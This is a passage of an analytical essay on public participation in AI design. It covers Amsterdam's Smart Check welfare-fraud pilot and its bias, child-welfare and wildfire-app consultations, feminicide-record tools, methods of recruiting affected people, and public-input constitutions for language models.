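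The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The pilot began between March and June 2023 (accounts differ) and was over by September. Before it began, the city had said in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model could judge which applications to investigate better than its staff could. In the pilot, the model led to more investigations and hardly improved the odds of finding a real problem. Its bias also reversed, so that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

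According to the city's website, the model seemed to do better than the old method and made fewer false accusations, but the site gives no figures. Lighthouse Reports' less favourable account is stronger evidence because Lighthouse designed its own tests and the city ran them on the real data. According to both accounts, the city could not rule out discrimination.

### What stopped Smart Check?

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. He based the decision on the pilot's results, and said the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The team had known since the first tests that the project would end if it could not fix the bias. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, but the city had gone on to correct the model, publish a description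 of it and test it on real people.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could continue with the corrected model "because it was fair". If the pilot had then led to fewer investigations and evenly spread mistakes, the city would very probably have continued again. The Participation Council would still have objected, since even a fair and accurate model would search everyone's data for a small minority of cases. The pilot tested whether the model worked without bias, and no result could have settled whether the city should search people's data this way at all.

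The objections may still have affected what happened after the pilot failed. De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the score at which the model flagged someone, although the bias would have been harder to explain. Without critics, an alderman might have granted the extra time. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found a biased pilot very hard to justify and that some parties "would have rightly criticized me".

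Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* likewise says that officials ended the project as political pressure mounted. But the pressure had several sources. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had formally recommended stopping a few weeks before the announcement. Councillors were uneasy, having first heard of the project only in March 2023. People also remembered the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud and the government resigned. The city's website says that councillors' concerns "reflected" those of the Participation Council. This shows that the two groups agreed, but not that the Participation Council influenced councillors, who could have formed the same concerns by reading the news.

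The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, before endorsing the decision in April. The proposal to abolish it was dated two weeks after Groot Wassink's announcement. According to the official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), an evaluation had found that the system was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check, and nothing suggests that the city was punishing the Participation Council for its advice. Rules that Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) published a year later provide for a new body of welfare clients and their representatives, which, like the old one, can only advise.

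The old process was still unfair after the city stopped the model. When the city tested its caseworkers for bias, it found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that ending the pilot meant choosing to go back to that process. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

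She and other advocates wanted the city to deal instead with benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the paperwork that recipients must file whenever their circumstances change, and officials' distrust of recipients. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. It would use similar data and methods, but a mistake would lead to an unnecessary letter rather than an unnecessary investigation. Smart Check had cost the city an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example on more staff to contact people in person.

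### Families who wanted other help

The Participation Council had to respond to a model that the city had already designed. In American research on child welfare, the organisers asked people whether agencies should use such models at all.

Since 2016, Allegheny County, which also uses a model to allocate housing, has scored families reported for suspected child abuse or neglect. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. Removal is a proxy for danger, but it also reflects the agency's habits, much as Smart Check's labels reflected investigators' judgement.

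Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, held seven design workshops with 35 people who had been affected by the child welfare system or worked in it. Participants worried that predictive models would continue or worsen the system's problems. They proposed using data to support families instead of scoring them, and also suggested alternatives that needed little or no technology. Suppose a neighbour reports a parent because the family's electricity is off. A risk score may help the agency decide whether to investigate, but help with the bill would address the reason for the report.

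This is good evidence that people who know the system can suggest problems that a developer of risk models would not think to solve. It is weaker evidence about what most families want. People who agree to spend time in a workshop on predictive models may have stronger feelings about them than others do, and children whom an investigation protected are unlikely to attend. The models may also do some good. In a randomised trial by the economists Grimon and Mills, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when child-protection workers could see an algorithm's scores. The trial doesn't resolve the participants' concerns, because it only compared workers with and without the scores. Nobody has compared spending on a model with spending the same money on families.

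The researchers did not run a child welfare agency, so no agency had to respond. In June 2022, the Associated Press reported that Oregon would stop using a screening algorithm inspired by Allegheny County's, to reduce disparities in which families it investigated. Oregon told its staff a few weeks after the news agency published an investigation of the Allegheny tool, and before Stapleton and colleagues presented their paper, so there is no reason to credit the workshops with the decision. Allegheny County kept its tool. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities.

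### Refusal as a result

The Participation Council and some of the workshop participants wanted no such system. "No" is a valid answer when officials ask whether to build something, and hearing it early saves the most money. Had Amsterdam accepted the council's advice in March 2022, it would have saved the cost of the pilot and spared some applicants a needless investigation. An organiser who hoped for a better model may still see the refusal as a failed consultation. De Koning said the council was never going to support Smart Check because there was "too much emotion in that group".

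Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi (2026), in *Towards Designing for Resilience*, define refusal as choosing not to use a technology, or using it only selectively, because it doesn't fit one's goals, values or circumstances. They treat refusal, like adopting or adapting AI, as a sign that people have learned to judge the technology. In Pittsburgh, they introduced BizChat, an AI tool for writing business plans, through four workshops at a feminist makerspace. The workshops taught business planning with AI as one tool among several, so a business owner who didn't like it could still learn something. The usage logs cover 30 people but leave out anyone who decided not to use the tool at all.

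A shop owner in Pittsburgh can refuse an AI tool on their own by closing the program. Welfare applicants in Amsterdam couldn't opt out individually because the city put every application through Smart Check, and a parent who has been reported cannot ask the agency to leave out the score. Applicants and parents like these can refuse only as a group, through a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council, which the city was free to overrule.

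Participants who reject a system also take a risk when they explain why. The Participation Council gave the use of age as one reason to abandon Smart Check, and the developers improved the model by removing that variable. They were right to do so, but the city could then present a model that welfare recipients had rejected as one that they had helped to shape. openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for city staff, credits the council with "valuable input" on the model's design and use. It mentions that the project eventually ended, but not that the council had asked for it to end. A simple remedy would be to record separately whether participants want the system and what they would change if the city built it anyway.

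### A tool for people who record killings of women

Activists in many countries keep their own records of feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender, where official figures are missing or incomplete. They often have to search the news for cases and read through many violent stories, a lot of them irrelevant. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team that included Catherine D'Ignazio worked with these activists on datasets and models to help them.

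The activists were doing this work before AI was involved, and they knew what they wanted to record and which part of the job was slow. The researchers therefore did not have to invent a problem and ask for reactions. The model would pick out news articles that probably described a relevant case, and people would still read the articles and decide what to record.

Even for this narrow task, the partners and researchers had to decide what the model should predict. They had to settle who counts as a victim of feminicide, and they revisited the question as they labelled articles and looked for the model's weak points. The answer depends on what a group records. A group that documents killings of Indigenous women, for example, needs a model that finds those cases, and a model might score well on average while missing them. Suppose that 95 out of 100 relevant articles are about other women. A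 model that finds all 95 and misses the remaining five would find 95% of the relevant articles but be useless to that group. The team therefore built models for particular groups of women instead of relying on one that worked for the majority, and the activists helped to judge whether the results were relevant to their work.

The partners had more influence over the question than participants in Amsterdam or the child-welfare workshops. The researchers needed their knowledge, and the partners could leave the project and continue their records without the model. But the activists were the tool's users, and relatives of the dead women in the records might disagree with an activist group about what to publish. Letting users set the task works well here because the activists and the families broadly share the aim of having the deaths counted. It would work poorly for Smart Check, whose users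 were the city's own staff.

A tool like this can save activists time and spare them some distressing reading. It is much harder to show that better records prevent killings, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge limits to what technology can do about the inequalities behind those killings.

### Residents and a wildfire app

Fires in January 2025 destroyed more than 16,000 buildings in and around Pacific Palisades, Altadena and Pasadena, in Los Angeles County. Some houses burned while houses next door survived, partly because of differences in plants, building materials and the space between homes. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smartphone app that would estimate each property's wildfire risk and recommend ways to reduce it. The app would combine residents' photographs of the outside of their homes with satellite, weather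 and other data.

The researchers consulted residents between December 2025 and March 2026, before anyone had trained a model. They had only a sketch of eight screens, which included an invented score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10 points. Seven residents discussed the idea in a 90-minute online meeting and filled in a survey. Another 23 watched a recording of the presentation and answered the same survey.

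Two-thirds of the 30 people said they were likely or very likely to use the app. The most common worry was privacy and data security, chosen by 18 of the 28 people who answered that question. One person feared that the developers might sell their information to insurers, while others hoped the app would help them keep their insurance by showing what to fix. At the meeting, residents named dangers that a photograph of one house can miss, including wind, vacant lots and neighbours who neglect their gardens. Some asked what "72/100 High Risk" meant.

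Hosseini and colleagues turned these answers into a table they call the AI Value Map. Each of its nine rows lists something residents care about, the evidence for it, the design requirements that follow and what could go wrong if the developers ignore them. The row on privacy cites the 18 people who were worried and the comment about insurers. Under its requirements, the app must explain how it will use and store the data before anyone uploads a photograph. It must also let people delete their data, and it may share data with third parties only if the resident separately agrees. Another row, based on the remarks about neighbours and vacant lots, requires the app to explain which conditions beyond the property affect the property's score.

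The map lets people check later whether the developers listened to residents. Most consultations end in a report, and readers cannot tell which features of the finished system, if any, came from it. If the developers of the wildfire app eventually send scores to insurers by default, anyone can point to the requirement in the map that they broke. However, nobody has tested the requirements in a working app yet, and the researchers wrote them without having residents approve the wording, although they plan to refine them with residents later.

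The researchers consulted residents early, but only after deciding to build an app that used photographs to score individual properties. They asked what stood out in this plan, what risk factors it lacked and which features would be useful, but not whether a score was what people needed. The survey gives some reason to doubt that it was. When asked what might stop them from acting on the app's advice, 19 of 29 people chose cost, and only one doubted that the advice would reduce their risk. If money is the main obstacle, a programme that pays for fire-resistant roofs might protect more homes than an app that recommends them. A model could still help by identifying the households where a grant would do the most good, though its target and customer would be different.

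The sample also included few of the people the project was meant to help. The researchers particularly encouraged residents of the three fire-damaged communities to take part, but only three of the 30 participants lived in Pasadena and none lived in Altadena or Pacific Palisades. Five in six had never been evacuated because of a wildfire or had property damaged by one. Nearly two-thirds lived in homes that they or their families owned, so renters, who may need a landlord's permission to cut down a tree, had less of a say. Hosseini and colleagues present the results as exploratory and want to work with the fire-damaged communities next. They could then discuss the goal with residents as well as the requirements.

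### Comparing the four projects

| Project | Who could change the question? | Who could stop the project? | What evidence is there of an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | City officials. The Participation Council could influence only the variables. | The alderman, with the city council's support | Developers removed variables after the council objected. Its effect on the decision to stop is uncertain. |
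| Child-welfare workshops | Participants, but only within the workshops | The agencies that owned the tools | Participants proposed alternatives. No agency is known to have acted on them. |
| Feminicide records | The activists and researchers together | Either side, by withdrawing | The activists' work determined the task and the labels. An effect on violence is unproven. |
| Wildfire app | The researchers | The researchers | Residents' answers led to written requirements, which are untested. |

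None of these projects is a controlled test of participation. No similar city built Smart Check without a Participation Council, and the feminicide project differed from the others in its purpose and users as well as in who set the task. Even the clearest effect, the removal of age from Smart Check, is hard to assess because nobody has reported how the model would have treated older and younger applicants if the developers had left age in.

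## Who counts as affected, and what if it is nearly everyone?

Amsterdam could list the people its welfare-fraud model would affect, because they had all applied to the city for welfare. A company planning a new system often can't make such a list, because who is affected depends on what it builds, and it needs those people to help decide that. Political theorists call a similar puzzle the *boundary problem*, in which a group can't vote on who belongs to it until somebody has decided who may vote.

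Suppose a supermarket chain gets 30,000 applications a year for 2,000 jobs and wants AI to help it choose. A system that predicts how long people will stay would tend to count against students. One that predicts how managers will rate new staff would count against anyone managers tend to dislike. The chain might instead decide that its real problem is staff turnover and spend the money on more regular shifts, which would mostly affect current workers. The chain can't tell which people to consult until it has chosen one of these options, and by then it has framed the problem without them.

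### Drawing the line

Goodin gives the widest answer, counting everyone whom any possible decision might affect. For the supermarket, that means anyone who might apply, the current staff, the families who depend on their wages and the customers they serve. Usefully, it includes the current staff before anyone has thought of changing their shifts. But it covers most of the country, so the chain can't use it to choose which 20 people to invite to a meeting. It is more useful as a checklist. The chain could list several options, including building nothing, and ask whom each would hurt.

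A much narrower answer counts only people subject to the decision, here the 30,000 applicants. The chain has their names, and they have a strong claim because the system will judge them directly. But this answer leaves out people who don't apply because they have heard that software will reject them, as well as the staff who have to train whoever the system picks. It also accepts the company's framing, which gives participants little reason to bring up shifts.

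Young would start with the people most likely to be harmed. For the supermarket, they might include disabled people, people who have been in prison and people with long gaps in their work history because of illness. Young accepts that they won't represent everyone, but expects the changes they prompt to protect other people too. This is plausible for some changes, since a system that stops penalising gaps caused by illness may also treat parents who took time off more fairly. However, the chain may misjudge who is most at risk, because it has to decide before it has a system to test.

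The chain doesn't have to get the list of affected people right the first time. It could start with the people who seem most at risk and ask them who is missing. If they suggested more regular shifts, it would bring in current staff before going further, and it would stop when a round of discussion turned up nobody new. The first people to join would still have a head start in shaping the discussion, and a company that disliked where it was going could stop early. But this is better than fixing the list at the beginning, when the company knows least about who is affected.

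### Finding people to take part

Once the chain knows which groups it wants, it can pick people at random, go through community organisations or put out an open call.

With random selection, the chain can't fill the panel with people who agree with it, and people without strong opinions have a chance to take part. But a random panel can easily leave out small groups. If 2% of applicants have a long gap in their work history because of illness, a panel of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of them (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). The chain could reserve seats for them, but then it has to decide which other groups should get reserved seats.

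A disability charity could find such people quickly. Its staff may also have seen hundreds of rejected applications and noticed patterns that no single applicant could see. But the charity's director may disagree with its members, and many people belong to no organisation. Rejected supermarket applicants, for example, don't have a union, and the union for current staff might prefer a system that favours their relatives.

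An open call is cheap and can bring in people the organisers never thought of, which helps when they don't know who is affected. But it favours people with free time, confidence and strong opinions. The chain could use an open call to discover who is worried, community organisations to reach more people like them, and a lottery to choose among those who are willing.

AI researchers rarely recruit so systematically. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined how 37 AI projects found participants and interviewed five researchers. The projects tended to recruit people who would use a system or create its data. Some left out people who were harder to involve and less directly connected to the tool, such as the patients of health-care workers who would use it. Researchers usually started the process, most often by approaching an organisation.

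All five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold calls had mixed results, and one interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without finding a partner. Another interviewee said recruiting only through contacts would be much easier but would mean "talking to the same people with the same interests". A third had left out a whole group of people because the approvals and other arrangements could have added years to the study, and regretted it.

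Three of the five said that non-profits were no longer using the algorithms they had received. In some cases the project had ended or the researchers had moved to other universities. In others, the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. One collaboration collapsed just before launch, although the non-profit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at first. Some partners still benefited in other ways, such as more funding, better data collection or more credibility with governments.

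Kim and colleagues approached ten researchers they already knew of and didn't interview any of the community groups, so three out of five can't be read as a failure rate. Software can also fall out of use even when its makers recruited participants well. But the interviews suggest that organisers should decide who will maintain a system when they ask people to help design it. Otherwise, participants may spend months choosing the right target for a tool that nobody runs a year later.

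### Pay, time and repeated requests

Kim and colleagues gave each researcher a $50 gift card for an hour's interview. At that rate, the 30 to 50 hours that each member of the Greenville obesity group put in would cost $1,500 to $2,500 per person, or up to $50,000 for a panel of 20. That is a lot for a charity but about a tenth of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. An organisation that finds and supports participants also needs money for its own staff. One interviewee said that funding for this kind of project was harder to find than funding for defence and security, and another said that there was little money for maintaining systems afterwards.

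Someone who works nights may be unable to attend even if they are paid, so projects in the study offered online sessions and flexible hours. Payments can reduce a participant's means-tested benefits, so organisers should check this before offering any.

If every organiser follows Young's advice, the same few groups will get most of the requests. Suppose a city has one charity for people leaving prison, and ten AI projects each want two of its staff at five two-hour meetings. That is 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one person. The charity may reasonably say no, and an organiser who doesn't know about the other nine projects may mistake this for a lack of interest.

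Refusal may also reflect distrust. One interviewee said that researchers are "always working in the wake of" what their university has done to a community. Kim and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their failed attempts to recruit people, which papers usually omit. This would show which communities are missing. Organisers could also save people time by reading what those people have already told others. The supermarket chain could look up what disabled people have said about hiring software before asking them again.

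### When a community disagrees

Suppose the chain recruits 100 applicants and asks them whether the system should predict performance in a short work trial, a manager's rating after three months, or how long the person stays. The applicants fall into three groups.

| Group | Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with gaps in their work history | 40 | Work trial | Manager's rating | Length of stay |
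| Experienced shop workers | 35 | Manager's rating | Length of stay | Work trial |
| Parents who want a steady job | 25 | Length of stay | Work trial | Manager's rating |

The work trial beats the manager's rating by 65 votes to 35, the manager's rating beats length of stay by 75 to 25, and length of stay beats the work trial by 60 to 40. So the majority's preferences form a cycle, as the shelter residents' preferences did when they had to choose a target for a housing tool.

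When preferences form a cycle, two reasonable voting methods can produce different winners, even if everyone is honest and nobody controls the agenda. If each person votes once for their favourite, the work trial wins with 40 votes. If each person gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, the manager's rating wins with 110 points, against 105 for the work trial and 85 for length of stay. Whichever option the chain adopts, it can truthfully say that it consulted applicants, even though a majority of them preferred another option.

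Cycles are probably not very common. Three people can rank three options in 216 ways (6 × 6 × 6), and only 12 of these produce a cycle, so random rankings would produce one about 6% of the time. Cycles can't occur when the options lie on a scale and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite. If the question is whether to ignore gaps of up to 6, 12 or 24 months, for example, one answer will beat or tie with each of the others. But the options for a target variable are usually different kinds of thing that don't lie on a scale.

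The chain should therefore publish the result of each comparison as well as the winner. It could also train a model on each target. If the models trained on the work trial and the manager's rating pick almost the same people, the panel can stop arguing about which of those two targets to use.

### A model with no single problem

General-purpose models together have more than a billion users, and they also affect people who have never used one, such as a job applicant whose CV a manager pastes into a chatbot. Developers decide how a model should behave in general, and other people later decide what to use it for.

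*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant to do almost anything. One cause is that the companies in control have little incentive to share power. Another is that people find it hard to discuss harms without knowing the setting, which would be true even if a public body built the model. A teacher could say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in their own classroom, but less about whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

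Suresh, Young and colleagues therefore propose participation at three layers. The "foundation" is the base model. Above it is a "subfloor", where organisations in one field, such as health care or journalism, share data, tests and rules. The "surface" is a particular use, such as a chatbot at one clinic.

In one of their examples, a hospital considers a tool that listens to appointments and writes the doctor's notes. It has to understand many accents and dialects, but a single clinic may have too few recordings to test this. At the subfloor, patient organisations would pool recordings from several communities and decide which errors to look for. A group in a mostly Black community might ask for checks on maternal health. At the surface, patients and staff at each hospital would decide whether they wanted the tool at all. If they did, they could build on the shared tests.

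A similar approach could work for the supermarket chain. Unions, disability organisations and employers might put together a set of test applications, some with employment gaps caused by illness or prison, and publish how each base model ranks them. Applicants and staff at the chain could then spend their time considering whether to use a model and what it should look for.

The subfloor can also give people influence over the base model. For example, writers and publishers jointly demand payment for the use of their work in training, because separate lawsuits are expensive and no single writer has enough leverage. This might work because AI developers want the work that writers and publishers own, but job applicants have nothing comparable to withhold.

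The proposal is sensible, but its examples are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues leave open how to draw the boundaries between subfloors. A body that tried to represent everyone who speaks English would be almost as remote from them as the company is. Many conversations also don't belong to any one field. Someone who asks a chatbot at home about chest pain, an unpaid bill and a divorce may never use a system covered by a subfloor for health, finance or law. Participation in those fields would help that person only if it also changed the base model.

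Some organisations focus on a single field. CDAC Network, for example, is planning a framework through its *SAFE AI Project* to give people affected by crises a say in how humanitarian agencies use AI. It has described the project's aims but not yet any results.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, made the best-documented attempt to involve the public in shaping the base model itself. Anthropic trains its models partly with Constitutional AI, in which an AI system compares possible answers against a written list of principles, the constitution, and the model learns from the comparisons. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write the list.

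The sample was 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which the survey company did not track. It excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements, by choosing agree, disagree or pass, and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements as examples, and each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and ideas that a constitution could not put into effect, such as having the AI report crimes, which left 275.

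Software then sorted participants into groups by how they had voted, and found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers ranked each statement by its *group-aware consensus*, which is the estimated share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one support a statement. Overall support is 80%, but the score, which multiplies the two groups' support rates, is 0.95 × 0.50 ≈ 0.48. A statement that 75% of each group supports has less overall support but a higher score, 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

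To keep the two constitutions comparable, the researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% support in each group if the groups agree equally. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, ending with 75 principles.

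*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as a kind of majority rule, though a bare majority would have fallen far short. The rule protects only minorities large enough for the software to detect. If 95% of both groups support a statement, it scores 0.90 and easily qualifies, even if the other 5% are the people it would harm.

### What the public's constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's constitution put more emphasis on being objective, presenting all sides and being accessible to people with disabilities.

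Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased on all nine dimensions, including disability. The public's model and the standard one scored about the same on a test of knowledge and language (72.3% and 72.4%) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The models' harmlessness scores differed by a barely significant amount, but it is unclear which model the difference favours, because the measure is called "harmlessness" in the paper's text and "harmfulness" in its table.

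This is good evidence that a developer can train a working model on principles from the public, but weaker evidence that public involvement reduces bias. The public's list included several instructions to be unbiased, and the same wording from Anthropic's staff would presumably have had the same effect. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution.

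Some results would probably have surprised the people who voted. One principle favours the "least scary" response, and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined while the standard model wrote one. Participants voted on general statements without seeing how a model would apply them, and Huang and colleagues suggest showing people examples in future. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

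Participants did influence how the model answers, but they did not discuss what it should be for, whether Anthropic should build it or who should be allowed to use it. Suresh and colleagues, using Delgado and colleagues' terms, judge that rule-writing exercises like this one "include" participants in some respects but only "consult" them on what is at stake.

### Public input since then

Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from this research and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes as a detailed account of Anthropic's own vision for Claude's values and behaviour.

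Its largest exercise since then has been a week of interviews in December 2025, when an AI interviewer asked Claude users about their hopes and fears for AI. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, people in 159 countries answered in 70 languages. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page says the team behind such research uses its findings to change Claude's behaviour, its tests and its products.

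Interviews let people raise subjects that a list of statements would miss, and one person described losing a technical support job to a company's plan to use AI. But Claude's developer invited only its own users, and inviting more of them would still have excluded affected people who don't use Claude. A technical support worker who lost a job the same way but had never used Claude could not have taken part, and neither could most of the applicants an employer might use Claude to assess.

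For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked a smaller but more carefully chosen group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review between 5 and 20 requests each. For each request, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. An AI system ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with the system about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

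Because these participants saw actual answers, they had a better idea of what they were choosing than the Americans who had voted on "least scary". But OpenAI chose the requests, and everyone had to be able to read English. The AI system had also learned from earlier data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may reflect that training and not the Model Spec. OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The researchers did not check the final wording with participants.

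OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes to the document. It also says that anyone at the company can propose a change and that staff from several departments approve the final version. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised the document around five values. The 80% figure therefore describes agreement with an older version.

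Other companies have consulted the public. Young describes forums that Meta ran with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Thousands of people from around the world considered questions such as whether users should have romantic relationships with chatbots. Young admires the scale but finds that such projects tend to produce rather abstract advice.

### Can the public stand in for people at risk?

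A random sample can represent people at risk when most people share their interests and understand the danger. Almost anyone could be scammed, for example, and the American participants produced a principle against helping scammers. A company that selects participants at random can also better defend itself against the charge that it picked people who would agree with it.

The sample is much less useful when few people are at risk. Suppose one American adult in 200 depends on a screen reader. A sample of 1,002 would include about five of them. Participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, and there were 275 statements. If Polis had shown the statements at random, each statement would have received, on average, less than one vote from those five people, so what they knew about badly designed software would have had almost no effect on the result.

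Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, which made their sample less representative of the people AI affects. They assumed the exclusion would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42% can also be affected, for example when an employer's software rejects their job applications. Including them would have required more time to explain the technology, and Huang and colleagues recommend allowing more time for communities with little experience of AI.

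A search for consensus can also exclude the issues that people at risk most want to discuss. One of the researchers' example statements was that the AI should "prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". None of the 75 final principles gives such communities priority, although several call for equal treatment. The public may have had good reasons for this preference, but a group that wants an exception to a popular rule will almost always lose under a method that rewards broad agreement.

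The accessibility principle is the best evidence for the other side, because a general sample of people asked for something Anthropic's staff had left out. The published results don't show whether disabled participants proposed it or would have worded it differently, because Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. A developer could find out by running the exercise twice, once with a random sample and once with people recruited through disability organisations, and publishing both lists of principles before choosing what to train on.

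## Why does participation often leave the problem unchanged?

Even when an organiser recruits the right people and pays them properly, the finished system may do exactly what its developers first planned. Surveys of participatory AI disagree about how often participants shape the problem, mainly because the researchers counted different things.

### How often do participants shape the problem?

Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers about designing AI systems with participatory methods. Two of the researchers coded each paper for why people took part, what they could influence, who they were and how they took part. All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface. Only eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them influence the model itself, such as its inputs or the score at which it would act.

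Most participants had little time to change anything. Of the 68 projects that asked about people's preferences or values, 57 met with participants only once. Community members stayed involved from start to finish in three of the 80 projects.

None of the projects let participants rule out AI. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers included only papers about designing an AI system, which would leave out projects where residents persuaded the team not to build one.

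*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) reports a much higher figure. People took part in problem formulation in 85 (65%) of the 131 projects in its collection, most of which began since 2018. They helped train a model in only 16. The largest group, 39 projects, was community-led, and only six projects were public consultations.

But Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed a way for people to influence decisions, and excluded projects that merely tested a product on users, so the figure was bound to be high. Mushkani warns that the results describe the collection and not the whole field, and that searching mostly in English and German probably missed many local projects.

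In *Participatory AI Justice in HCI*, Lupetti, Zaga and Cila (2026) reviewed 26 articles on human-computer interaction (HCI) published between January 2019 and July 2025. They selected these from 202 search results that mentioned participatory AI and had "design" and "justice" in the abstract. They coded the articles using principles from the design justice movement, which wants the people a design affects to lead the design process. Eighteen of the 26 focused on defining the problem.

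That count includes articles arguing that people *should* take part at this stage, and five of the 18 are works of theory or method. The researchers judged that ten of the 26 mainly exchanged information with participants. Only five attempted or recommended a partnership with shared power. Lupetti and colleagues conclude that participation aimed at justice is still more an ambition than a reality.

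The figures of 10% in 2023 and 65% in 2026 don't establish that there has been progress. To measure any change, someone would have to repeat Delgado and colleagues' search on newer papers and code them in the same way. For now, their figure is the best available estimate for published research projects, and nobody has a comparable one for companies.

### Voting on a question somebody else has set

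In some projects, participants have real power over a question they did not choose. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes work with a service that transports donated food. Someone has to decide where each donation goes, and the fairest choice may not be the most efficient. Each participant built a model of their own views, and these models voted on their behalf.

Suppose a bakery offers 50 loaves. A shelter two miles away and a food pantry nine miles away, in a much poorer area, could both use them. A volunteer driver's model might rank the shelter higher because it is close, while a pantry manager's model might weight poverty more heavily. The combined votes determine how much each consideration matters, so the developers do not have to decide this themselves.

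This gave participants more influence over an algorithm than people had in most of the projects Delgado and colleagues reviewed. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident their models represented their beliefs, and that the process became fairer. But the models could vote only on where to send food. A pantry manager who would rather have money, or who thinks donations arrive too close to their expiry date, could not express that through a vote.

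This limit may be reasonable for a food-donation service, but it did more harm in a Danish project that Bondre describes in an overview of participatory AI. Data scientists began with a plan for an algorithm that would profile individual jobseekers, but the caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions in how their organisation worked. Changing the weights in a profiling model could not have fixed those contradictions.

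People may also change their minds during such an exercise. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that many participants in a project on allocating resources ended with very different priorities. Someone who at first wanted resources close to home might begin to consider other people's poverty. A model trained on that person's early answers would keep casting votes based on views the person no longer held.

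### What the official record leaves out

An agency usually decides how to record a consultation before holding it. It may count meetings, sort comments by theme and list the changes it made. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) argues that these records favour requests an agency can easily process and filter out those that would limit its power, such as a demand not to use the system. The paper calls this the "legibility trap".

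Suppose a mother tells a public meeting that a county's risk model counts her use of public benefits against her, while a richer parent's visits to a private therapist don't appear in county records. A note-taker might file her comment under "data concerns". The county could then announce better data security and record that it had responded, even though the model would still count her benefits against her.

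Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents about three American cases, comparing official accounts with what community groups had said. One case was Allegheny County's tool for scoring families reported for child abuse or neglect. In one document, the county calls community engagement a priority and mentions six meetings. The outside "stakeholders" named in the county's evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents shows an affected family taking part. In separate research, families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger, but Pandey and Saxena did not find that objection in any official document.

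This is good evidence that the county's records are incomplete, but weaker evidence that the records caused the loss, because if no families attended the meetings, a note-taker had nothing to misfile.

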